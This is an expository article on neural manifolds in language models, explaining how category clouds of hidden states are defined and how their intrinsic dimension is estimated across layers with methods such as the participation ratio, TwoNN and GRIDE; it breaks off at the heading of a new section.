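# Neural manifolds in language models: how abstract categories cluster and how their dimension changes across layers

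## Hidden states, categories and manifolds

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. It does this in many steps, and at each step researchers can record long lists of numbers from the network. Each recording is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The recordings for many inputs of one category, such as nouns, chemistry exam questions or sentences that express fear, form a cloud of points. Researchers call this cloud a neural manifold, a term borrowed from neuroscience. They study whether the clouds of different categories are separate, how many dimensions each cloud fills, and how both change from input to prediction.

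Recording hidden states requires access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers set during training. Most of these models have no more than about 32 billion weights. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had rarer access because they work at the AI company Anthropic. Their paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examines emotion concepts inside the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

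### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a table that assigns a vector, the embedding, to each. The word "bank" starts from the same embedding in every sentence. A stack of layers then updates the vectors one step at a time. In a transformer, the type of network behind all the language models discussed here, each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. The attention step adds information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network adds the result of a further computation on that position alone. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector for the token at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

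$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)},$$

where $a$ comes from attention and $m$ from the feed-forward network. This vector $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the next one.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five typical models in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. Each has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so every hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. The distance between two points is still the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Nobody can picture this space, but a computer can easily calculate distances in it. A text of 20 tokens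 yields 640 hidden states in one of these models, one for each token at each layer.

The hidden states have the same width at every layer. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that if a cloud of points fills more dimensions at layer 15 than at layer 3, a larger space cannot be the cause.

### Which point stands for the input

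A text has one hidden state per token at every layer, so a researcher who wants one point per text must choose which to use. Cheng and colleagues used the last token's. Their models are decoders, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text. The model also predicts the next token from this position. Their texts were 20-token extracts that could break off mid-sentence, so the last token could be any kind of token.

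When the category is a class of words, the natural choice is to record the hidden state at the word's own token. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) did this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, averaging over the pieces when the tokeniser had split the word. In a decoder, this hidden state can reflect only the context to the left. In "the bank of the river", for example, the model computes the hidden state at "bank" without any information from "river". Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, took four consecutive sentences from Wikipedia, picked a target word in the fourth and cut the text off right after it. The target word is then also the last token, with three full sentences of context before it.

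A third option is to average over all positions. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) did this in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, a study of transformers for proteins and images, to compare sequences of different lengths. Averaging suits a property of the whole sequence, but it dilutes a category carried by only one word out of fifty.

The choice of hidden state can reverse a result. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) reports measurements on BERT, an encoder (its attention reaches in both directions) that learned by filling in missing words. In one condition, the researchers replaced the word with a placeholder and recorded the hidden state there; in the other, they left the word in place. They then computed manifold capacity, a measure of how well flat boundaries can separate many categories. From layer to layer,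 parts of speech became easier to separate at the placeholder but harder to separate at the actual word. This makes sense because the placeholder starts with no information about the missing word and accumulates it, whereas the actual word starts out distinct and then takes on its context.

Decoders raise a related difficulty because the hidden state at one token is used to predict the next. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) sorts hidden states by the current word, so the state at "dog" in "the old dog barked" counts as a noun. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) sorts them by the next token, which puts the same state under "barked". Both methods are valid, but the two studies describe different clouds of points. Vallisa and colleagues note that a decoder's last layer encodes the next token more than the current one, so the mismatch should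 matter most there.

### Abstract categories

An abstract category is a set of inputs that share a meaning or a role rather than a surface form. Nouns are an abstract category because "table", "argument" and "Tuesday" share a grammatical role but not a spelling. All occurrences of the word "table" also form a category, but not an abstract one, since they share a surface form. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* covers both kinds, with 80 frequent words as one set of categories and 33 parts of speech as another, along with classes of meaning and types of name such as persons and places.

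Categories can also apply to whole texts, such as the subject of a question or the emotion in a passage. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and academic subjects and recorded the hidden state of the last token in each prompt. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested emotion categories on eight datasets in five languages, so two texts with the same label may have no words in common.

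The labels used to define categories are not always clean. Osman and colleagues used software to mark parts of speech, and to limit its errors they kept only words that it marked as nouns in at least 80% of their occurrences. With emotion labels, the problem is that people draw the lines between emotions loosely. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) describes classifiers trained on hidden states to assign one of seven labels: joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and neutral. In a two-dimensional plot of the classifiers' outputs, anger and disgust lay almost on top of each other for all four models. This overlap may come from the models, the classifiers or the labels, and the plot alone doesn't show which.

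Psychologists call a word abstract if people rate it low on concreteness, which is how far it refers to something one can perceive. "Justice" is abstract in this sense and "banana" is concrete. An abstract category can still be made up of concrete words, as "fruit" is, or contain both kinds, as the category of nouns does. Hu and colleagues study abstract words in the psychologists' sense. They changed the prompt around each of about 1,000 words and measured how the hidden state moved. Abstract words moved in more scattered directions than concrete ones, with correlations between concreteness and scatter from −0.21 to −0.41 in the four models for which they report it. The effect is modest but consistent. It concerns single words in changing contexts, so it doesn't show how the members of a category, such as nouns or chemistry questions, are arranged as a group.

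### From faces to word classes

The geometric picture comes from the study of vision. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, asked how a brain recognises a face from any angle. The eye sends its signal through about a million retinal ganglion cells. If each cell's activity is one coordinate, a glimpse of a face is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. As the face turns left and right, the point moves along a curve, and if the face also nods, the point moves over a curved surface. DiCarlo and Cox called this surface the object manifold. It has two dimensions, one for each way the head can move, even though the space containing it has about a million.

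A second face has its own surface. DiCarlo and Cox compared the two surfaces to sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never cross, so the signal contains the information about whose face it is, but no flat plane can separate them. To test this comparison, they rendered two model faces at 120 by 120 pixels, with mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting, and found the surfaces thoroughly tangled in the resulting 14,400 dimensions. On their account, the successive stages of the visual system untangle the surfaces until a flat boundary can separate them, a condition called linear separability.

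*Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), a review of work on brains and artificial networks, extends the idea from single objects to categories. All images of dogs, across viewing angles, sizes and breeds, form one dog manifold, and telling dogs from cats means separating two manifolds. This is a bigger step than it looks, because turning a head is a continuous motion that traces out a surface, but there is no continuous path of real animals from a poodle to a mastiff. The idea is even harder to apply to word classes, since nothing lies between "table" and "argument".

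The category manifold is the set of hidden states that a model produces, at one layer, for all inputs of one category. Researchers only ever have a sample of this set, and sometimes a small one. The BERT study, for example, drew 50 instances per category in a space of 768 dimensions. Fifty points always fit inside a flat subspace of at most 49 dimensions, so a low dimension in such a sample is partly due to the sample size.

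### Smooth manifolds and clouds of points

The word has a stricter meaning in mathematics, where a manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space around each of its points, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. A circle is a manifold, but a figure of eight is not, because its crossing never looks like a single line, however closely one zooms in. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) stress in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* that a manifold can be simple in itself and still twist through many dimensions. One angle is enough to locate a point on a ring, so the ring's intrinsic dimension is one, but a flat ring takes up two dimensions of the surrounding space and a warped ring takes up three or more. They describe an example from mice, in which the activity of the cells that track head direction forms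 a warped ring.

Chung and Abbott concede that most "neural manifolds" fail the mathematical definition, because recordings are noisy and sample the possible stimuli sparsely. They call these point-cloud manifolds, meaning sets of points that presumably have some smooth underlying structure. Hu and colleagues applied the same construction to language models. Neuroscientists have not agreed on one usage of "manifold". *The geometry of cognition*, a 2026 review, reserves the word for structures whose geometry or topology is reproducible, and distinguishes these from subspaces that are only defined by an analysis.

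The reason to expect smooth structure is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data with very many coordinates lie on or near a manifold of far fewer dimensions. In the standard example, an image with random pixels is almost never a face, so faces must occupy a thin part of the space of all images. The data may all share a single manifold or, in a version of the hypothesis that Schulte and Rügamer discuss, lie on a union of separate manifolds, one per class, whose dimensions may differ. The evidence they cite for the union comes from images. Anyone who speaks of a "noun manifold" and a "verb manifold" is implicitly assuming something similar for language.

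Schulte and Rügamer argue that a language model's hidden states cannot form a manifold of positive dimension in the strict sense. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only countably many finite texts, and a model can turn them into only countably many hidden states. Every countable set has dimension zero by the standard mathematical definitions. A dimension of 10 or 20 for a set of hidden states can therefore only describe how the points spread out at some scale of distance, much as a sheet of dots looks two-dimensional from across the room.

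Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, lie on a smooth manifold. They counted how many other tokens lie within a given radius of each token. Near a point of a gently curved $d$-dimensional manifold, the count grows roughly as the radius to the power $d$, and an abrupt change in that growth is evidence against the manifold. The test rejected the hypothesis at many tokens in all four models they tried (GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B), and the local dimension varied widely from token to token. Strictly, rejection at a token means that the surface there is either irregular or sharply curved. The test did not cover hidden states deeper in the network, but its results make it safer to picture a category as a cloud of points and to use "category manifold" as a name for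 that cloud, without assuming it is smooth.

### Six points on a plane

A small example distinguishes several properties of such clouds that are easy to confuse. Category A consists of the points (1,0), (4,0) and (7,0), and category B consists of (1,2), (4,2) and (7,2). Each category lies on a horizontal line, so each is one-dimensional. The horizontal line at height 1 separates the two categories without error.

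The average of all six points is (4,1), and their squared distances from it add up to 42. The centroid of a category, which is the average of its points, is (4,0) for A and (4,2) for B. If we replace every point with the centroid of its category, the squared distances from (4,1) add up to 6. Differences between the categories therefore account for 6/42, or one seventh, of the variance. The other six sevenths lie within the categories, along the lines.

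Without labels, a clustering algorithm groups points only by their positions. The most common such algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The total squared distance from points to their centres never increases from one round to the next. The result depends on the starting centres, so users normally run the algorithm several times and keep the clustering with the lowest total. K-means returns k clusters even when the data contain no groups.

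With two clusters, the split into A and B has a total squared distance of 36. Putting (1,0) and (1,2) in one cluster and the other four points in the other gives 15, which is the minimum (the mirror image ties with it). So in the best k-means solution, each cluster is half A and half B. If k-means starts at the two category centroids, it will stay there, but a user who compares several runs will discard that solution because its total is higher.

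Moving the points changes some of these properties and leaves others alone:

| Category A | Category B | Dimension of each | Flat boundary separates them | Between-category share | Best two clusters match A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), (4,0), (7,0) | (1,2), (4,2), (7,2) | 1 | yes | 14% | no |
| (3.5,0), (4,0), (4.5,0) | (3.5,2), (4,2), (4.5,2) | 1 | yes | 86% | yes |
| (1,0), (4,0), (7,0) | (4,−2), (4,1), (4,4) | 1 | no | 4% | no |
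| (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | (10,0), (11,0), (10,1) | 2 | yes | 98% | yes |

In these four cases, clustering succeeds when the categories hold a large share of the variance, but this need not be true in general. The total variance is fixed, so minimising the distance within clusters maximises the share between them. The outcome therefore depends on whether some other split has a larger share than the categories do. On a plane, there is usually one long direction that provides such a split. In 4,096 dimensions, the categories could hold a seventh of the variance and still be the best split, provided the rest is spread thinly over many directions. Low dimension, separability, variance share and clustering are four different properties, and measuring one does not establish the other three.

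## How dimension is estimated and what the estimates mean

In the six-point example, each category visibly lies on a line, so its dimension is one. Researchers can't see the shape of ten thousand hidden states with 4,096 coordinates each, so they have to estimate its dimension. Some estimators count the straight directions along which the whole cloud of points spreads. Others use the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours to infer how many coordinates are needed to describe a small region of the cloud. Both results are called dimension, but they can differ greatly for the same cloud.

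### Counting straight directions

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a cloud has the largest variance, then the direction of largest variance at right angles to it, and so on through the whole space. The variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ along these directions are the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix. The participation ratio combines them into one number:

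$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $D$. Adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio but raises the rank, which counts the nonzero eigenvalues, by one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when the ratio is 20, for example, the 20 directions with the most variance typically account for 70 to 80% of the total variance.

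The participation ratio can differ from intrinsic dimension, as a circle shows. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 have coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The variance is 1/2 along each axis, so the participation ratio is $(1/2 + 1/2)^2 / (1/4 + 1/4) = 2$. The circle's intrinsic dimension is 1. The participation ratio is higher because it measures the flat space that the circle spans.

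The ratio can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. A Gaussian cloud with five coordinates of variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5 has eigenvalues of 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so its participation ratio is 25/10, or 2.5. The cloud still fills five dimensions, because no four coordinates determine the fifth. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, Levina and Bickel (2004) tested their nearest-neighbour estimator on clouds of this kind and found that its estimate did not drop until the correlation was very close to 1.

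### Too few inputs lower the ratio

A participation ratio computed from a sample is too low on average. For $P$ inputs and $Q$ recorded neurons, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q},$$

which holds when all three quantities on the right are large and the data vectors have similar lengths. The $1/Q$ term matters for brains, where an electrode array reaches only some of the neurons. In a language model researchers can record every coordinate, so only the number of inputs needs correcting. If the true ratio is 50, then 50 inputs give about 25, 500 inputs give about 45 and 5,000 give about 49.5. Two categories with the same true ratio will therefore look different if one has 50 examples and the other 500.

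The bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves. After centring, the denominator of the ratio is proportional to the sum of $(x_i \cdot x_j)^2$ over all pairs of inputs, including those with $i = j$. In a high-dimensional cloud, two different inputs are usually nearly perpendicular and contribute little, but every input is perfectly aligned with itself. In a small sample, these self-pairs dominate the sum and push the ratio down. Chun and colleagues correct this by averaging only over terms whose indices are all different. This makes the numerator and denominator each unbiased, although dividing one by the other still introduces a small bias.

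They tested the correction on a Llama 3 model with 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the last token's hidden state. As they reduced the number of sentences, the uncorrected ratio fell while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low at every layer, but its curve across layers kept the same overall shape. Small samples are therefore less of a problem when comparing layers on the same inputs than when comparing categories of different sizes.

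### A count that depends on the axes

The coordinates of a hidden state are partly arbitrary, because we can rotate every hidden state in a transformer and adjust the adjacent weights so that the network still gives the same output for every input. A measure of dimension meant to describe the model should not change under such a rotation. The participation ratio meets this requirement because rotation does not change the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

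Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, shows that parallel analysis, another common method, can give a different estimate when the data are rotated. The method shuffles each coordinate independently across the data points, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and then counts how many of the real eigenvalues exceed what shuffled data typically produce. Suppose that many points lie along the horizontal axis of a plane. Shuffling their horizontal coordinates only makes the points swap places, so the eigenvalues stay the same and the count is zero. Turning the line by 45 degrees doesn't change its shape, but shuffling the two coordinates separately now scatters the points across the plane. The largest shuffled eigenvalue drops to about half the real one, and the count becomes one.

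Karasan applied five such rewrites to each of five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights. He counted components for passages that a system might retrieve to answer a question, and used the counts in a score for whether the passage contained the answer. In the median comparison, 79% of passages received a different count after the rewrite. The count typically changed by only 2 components, from about 39, but this flipped a median of 26% of the yes-or-no decisions based on the score. Rerunning the analysis on the original model with new random shuffles flipped none of 1,200 decisions.

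Nearest-neighbour estimates avoid this problem if they use Euclidean distances, because rotation preserves them. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance first would reintroduce the problem, because the result depends on the choice of axes.

### Dimension from nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods use the same growth rule as the manifold test on token embeddings. In $d$ dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of points inside by about $2^d$. The density of the points is unknown, but it cancels out if we only compare distances from the same point to its neighbours.

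Levina and Bickel turn this into an estimator as follows. Choose a point $x$ and let $T_j$ be the distance to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. Assume that the density is constant out to the $k$-th neighbour. The $k-1$ nearer neighbours then lie at random inside a ball of radius $T_k$. A smaller ball of radius $t$ has a fraction $(t/T_k)^d$ of the volume, which is also the probability that a given one of these neighbours lies within $t$. Differentiating shows that the relative distance $u = t/T_k$ has the density $d\,u^{d-1}$. For the observed values $u_j = T_j/T_k$, the log-likelihood of a dimension $d$ is

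$$\ell(d) = (k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log u_j.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable:

$$\hat d = -\,\frac{k-1}{\log u_1 + \log u_2 + \cdots + \log u_{k-1}}.$$

Putting $k-2$ in the numerator instead of $k-1$ removes the bias to a first approximation. Levina and Bickel average the result over all points and over values of $k$ from 10 to 20. They estimate a dimension of 2.1 for a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space.

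Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, use only two neighbours, so the density has to be constant over a much smaller region. Their estimator is called TwoNN. Each point contributes the ratio $\mu = T_2/T_1$ of its two shortest distances. By the volume argument above, the probability that $\mu$ exceeds a value $m$ is $m^{-d}$. It follows that $\log\mu$ has an average of $1/d$, and the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

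$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^N \log \mu_i}.$$

Suppose that five points have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.08, 1.20 and 1.03. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.077, 0.182 and 0.030, which add up to 0.433. The estimated dimension is 5/0.433, or about 11.5. Ratios closer to 1 give a higher estimate.

Five points are far too few in practice. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) derives a confidence interval for this estimator. For these five ratios, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 24. The paper also shows that using $N-1$ in the numerator removes the bias, which lowers the estimate to 9.2. With 10,000 points, the random error shrinks to about 1% if the assumptions hold. The interval does not account for uneven density or noise, so a large sample can make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

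Instead of using the maximum-likelihood formula, Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$, where $F$ is the fraction of ratios up to $\mu$, and fit a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimated dimension. They discard the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can ruin the fit. In a 20-dimensional test set with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth.

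### Looking further than two neighbours

TwoNN uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, and at that scale noise can outweigh the structure of the data. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three-dimensional space and added a little noise to each coordinate. The spiral has dimension 1, because a single number determines the position along it. TwoNN estimated 2.99, because at the distance of the second neighbour the noise had spread the points in all three dimensions.

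Their remedy is GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, which compares more distant neighbours. Users usually take the $k$-th and the $2k$-th, so that $\mu = T_{2k}/T_k$. The quantity $\mu^d - 1$ is the volume of the shell between the two neighbours divided by the volume of the inner ball. Its distribution is known when the density is constant, and from it follows the density of the ratio:

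$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For $k=1$ this is TwoNN. For larger $k$ there is no closed formula for the best $d$, and a computer finds it numerically. A rule of thumb shows what the method measures: the ball out to the $2k$-th neighbour holds twice as many points, so it should have about twice the volume, and $\mu^d$ should be close to 2. If the 64th neighbour is 1.07 times as far away as the 32nd, the dimension is about $\log 2/\log 1.07$, or 10.

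The number $k$ sets the neighbourhood scale. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes choosing it as a trade-off between robustness to noise and a locally uniform density. A large neighbourhood averages out the noise, but the density is less likely to be constant across it. The usual advice is to try several scales and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate stays the same. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) does this separately for every model and training checkpoint and lists the chosen values of $k$.

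### Underestimation in high dimensions

All of these estimators underestimate the dimension when it is high. By the volume argument, the typical distance to a neighbour shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance takes 4 times as many points on a two-dimensional sheet, but $2^{50}$ times as many in 50 dimensions, about a million billion. Neighbourhoods in a high-dimensional cloud are therefore too large for the assumption of constant density to hold inside them. Many points also lie near the edge of the cloud, where part of the ball around them is empty.

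Levina and Bickel reported this bias in 2004 but thought it would rarely matter, because real data usually has a low dimension. Schulte and Rügamer, who are more concerned about it, drew 20 samples of 5,000 points from solid balls of each dimension they tested. Both TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew drastically as the dimension rose. The dimension of the surrounding space made little difference when the true dimension was fixed at 50.

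Schulte and Rügamer try to show that dimension estimates are unreliable even for comparing layers. The standard defence of these estimates is to treat each one as a lower bound and rely only on comparisons, since a layer with a higher estimate would still have a higher dimension if the bias were consistent.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Their argument needs a definition of dimension that does not depend on any estimator. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a data point falls within distance $r$ of $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

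$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

On an evenly covered sheet, this probability is proportional to $r^2$, so the limit is 2. TwoNN, GRIDE and the maximum-likelihood estimator are all designed to estimate this limit.

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most a constant factor $L$, so that $\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. All points within $\rho$ of $x$ then land within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $L\rho$ around $f(x)$ contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius $\rho$ around $x$. If the probability around $x$ shrinks like $\rho^d$ as $\rho \to 0$, the probability around $f(x)$ cannot shrink faster. The constant $L$ does not change the exponent, so the dimension at $f(x)$ is at most $d$.

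Linear layers, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them, so the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. But estimates typically increase over the early layers of both vision networks and language models. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not follow the true dimension even in relative terms.

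Schulte and Rügamer also estimated the dimension of single image categories in the vision network ResNet-34, and the estimates still rose. The rise there therefore does not come only from mixing several manifolds, one for each class. Because the theorem holds for each manifold separately, measuring one category at a time does not remove the conflict.

Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge in an appendix that standard dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. It is Lipschitz on any bounded set, so they restrict their claim to bounded inputs. The restriction matters little, since most current models normalise the hidden states just before attention, which keeps the inputs bounded. The appendix also lists discontinuous operations, such as sending a token only to its top-scoring subnetworks. A layer that switches between finitely many Lipschitz pieces cannot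 raise the dimension either, because the theorem applies to each piece.

The choice of hidden state causes a bigger difficulty. The theorem assumes that each layer's cloud is the image of the previous layer's cloud under a single function. This is true of the complete set of hidden states for a text, but not of the last token's hidden states alone, because attention brings in information from other positions. For example, if a thousand different prompts all end in a full stop, their last tokens start from the same embedding in Llama-3.1-8B, but later layers spread them out to many different points. No function can do this, because a function maps each point to only one point. Schulte and Rügamer explain that the last token's state draws on all earlier positions, yet they still count a rise in last-token estimates as a violation of the theorem, even though the theorem doesn't apply to that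 cloud.

For text, the argument instead uses Schulte and Rügamer's result about countable sets. If a hidden state has positive probability $c$, any ball around it has probability at least $c$, however small the radius. As the radius shrinks, the numerator in the definition of dimension stays bounded while the denominator goes to minus infinity, so the dimension is zero. This holds at every layer, so the true dimension of a language model's hidden states does not change across layers, and every positive estimate differs from it. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this argument to images, because one can imagine a smooth transition between two pictures but not between two tokens.

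### What makes the estimates rise

The estimates still follow a regular pattern, and Schulte and Rügamer looked for its source. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and applied GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second neighbours up to the 32nd and 64th. Over the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts.

This raises the estimate because it brings the ratio of the distances closer to 1. If a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1, the ratio is 1.1 and the estimate from that point alone is $1/\log 1.1$, or about 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.05 and raises the estimate to about 20.5. Multiplying both distances by 2 would leave the ratio and the estimate unchanged. In the later layers of the three models, the farther neighbours moved away slightly faster than the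 near ones, and the estimates fell a little.

The hidden states have the same width in every layer, so width can't explain the growth in distance. The angles between hidden states can't explain it either, because their average cosine similarity stayed roughly flat across layers, at about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The length of the hidden states did grow along with the neighbour distances, and Schulte and Rügamer regard this as the likely cause. But it can only be part of the explanation, because if a layer just doubled the length of every hidden state, all the distances would double and the dimension estimates wouldn't change. In their convolutional vision networks, the estimates rose in the early layers even though the lengths tended to shrink from layer to layer.

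Their last piece of evidence is more convincing. Let $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ be the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The entropy of these shares, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, is large when many directions have similar variance and small when a few dominate. It equals $\log D$ when the variance is split equally among $D$ directions. It behaves much like the participation ratio, which is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ in the same notation. In all three language models, and in the vision networks, the entropy changed across layers in a way that closely resembled the GRIDE estimates.

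The two could be linked in a simple way. Suppose a layer adds information specific to each prompt, spread over many directions that the cloud did not use before. The entropy goes up because the variance now covers more directions. The squared distance between every pair of prompts also grows by about the same amount. If it grows by 3, a prompt's neighbours at distances 1 and 1.1 move to $\sqrt{4}=2$ and $\sqrt{4.21}\approx 2.05$, and the estimate jumps from 10.5 to 39. Schulte and Rügamer suggest something similar when they propose that a model separates prompts from one another in order to predict their next tokens. But they did not manipulate the variance to see whether the estimates would respond, so the evidence for the link is only that the curves have matching shapes.

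### Dimension at a stated scale

Facco and colleagues had an answer to much of this criticism when they introduced TwoNN. They gave the example of a large moving molecule with $N$ atoms, whose positions vary in $3N$ dimensions. A perfect estimator with unlimited data would return $3N$, but that number would be useless because most of the movements are tiny vibrations. Chemists want to know the number of "soft" directions, in which the molecule can move appreciably. Counting these requires measuring dimension at a particular scale, not in the limit of zero distance. On this view, a dimension estimate for hidden states can be a useful description if it is reported with its scale and sample size.

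Schulte and Rügamer's theorem is compatible with this reply. In an artificial example, a line segment of length 1 is stretched to a length of 1,000 and laid back and forth across a unit square, with gaps of 0.001 between the rows. This map is Lipschitz with $L = 1{,}000$, and the result is still a curve of dimension 1. If we sample 10,000 points at random from the curve, nearest neighbours are typically about 0.005 apart, several times the gap between the rows, so TwoNN returns about 2. Before the map it would have returned about 1. The true dimension has stayed the same, but the higher estimate is correct at the scale of the sample, where the points now look like a filled square. Rising estimates in a network could be correct in the same sense.

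The reply does require that the estimate not be too sensitive to scale. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points from a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With samples of about 1,000 points, the estimate levelled off at 2, which justifies calling the sheet two-dimensional. With larger samples, neighbouring points were closer together and the noise raised the estimate.

Token embeddings offer little support for a single number of this kind. Robinson and colleagues estimated the dimension around every token in the vocabulary, both at smaller radii and at larger ones:

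| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | Tokens at which the test rejects a manifold | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The median falls by a factor of 8 in Mistral and by a factor of more than 300 in Llemma, which has the same vocabulary. A dimension estimate for these embeddings therefore means little unless the radius is also reported.

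With a significance level of one in a thousand and no correction for the number of tokens, the test would give 30 to 50 false alarms in vocabularies of this size, which is close to the counts in the table. But the smallest p-values, between about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$ after allowing for multiple tests, are far too low to be due to chance, so at least some of the rejections in each model are genuine. The test did not reject the hypothesis at the great majority of tokens, which neither confirms it nor rules it out there.

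Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, in which a low-dimensional surface has extra directions that matter only at short range. A cable, for example, looks like a line from a distance but has thickness close up, much like the noisy sheet of Facco and colleagues. Under this hypothesis, the estimated dimension can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. The test rejected the looser hypothesis less often, at no more than 19 tokens in GPT-2, 3 in Mistral, 1 in Llemma and none in Pythia.

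In the deeper layers, which that test did not cover, a plateau is weaker evidence than it appears. The 64th neighbour is roughly 8 times as far away as the first in two dimensions, but only about $64^{1/20}$, or 1.23, times as far in 20 dimensions. An estimate that stays at 20 from the first neighbour to the 64th has therefore held steady while the radius grew by only about a quarter. Using fewer points to test larger distances barely helps, because doubling the typical neighbour distance in 20 dimensions would require discarding all but about one point in a million.

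Even a stable estimate is useful only if it reveals something that the eigenvalues do not. The matching curves that Schulte and Rügamer found suggest that entropy, which is easier to interpret, would often be enough to describe how a cloud changes across layers. But Karasan cites some evidence that nearest-neighbour dimension adds information. In a 2025 study of models during training by Lee and colleagues, it tracked how models combine the meanings of words, while linear measures tracked more superficial properties of the text. Reporting both kinds of measure takes almost no extra work once the hidden states are saved.

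The formulas imply that when categories are compared, their clouds should contain the same number of points and the estimator should use the same neighbours in each. The inputs should also match in properties that affect the estimate but are unrelated to the category, such as the number of different words among the measured tokens. Otherwise, a gap between the dimensions of nouns and verbs could come entirely from how the researchers chose their examples.

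## Whether labelled categories can be separated

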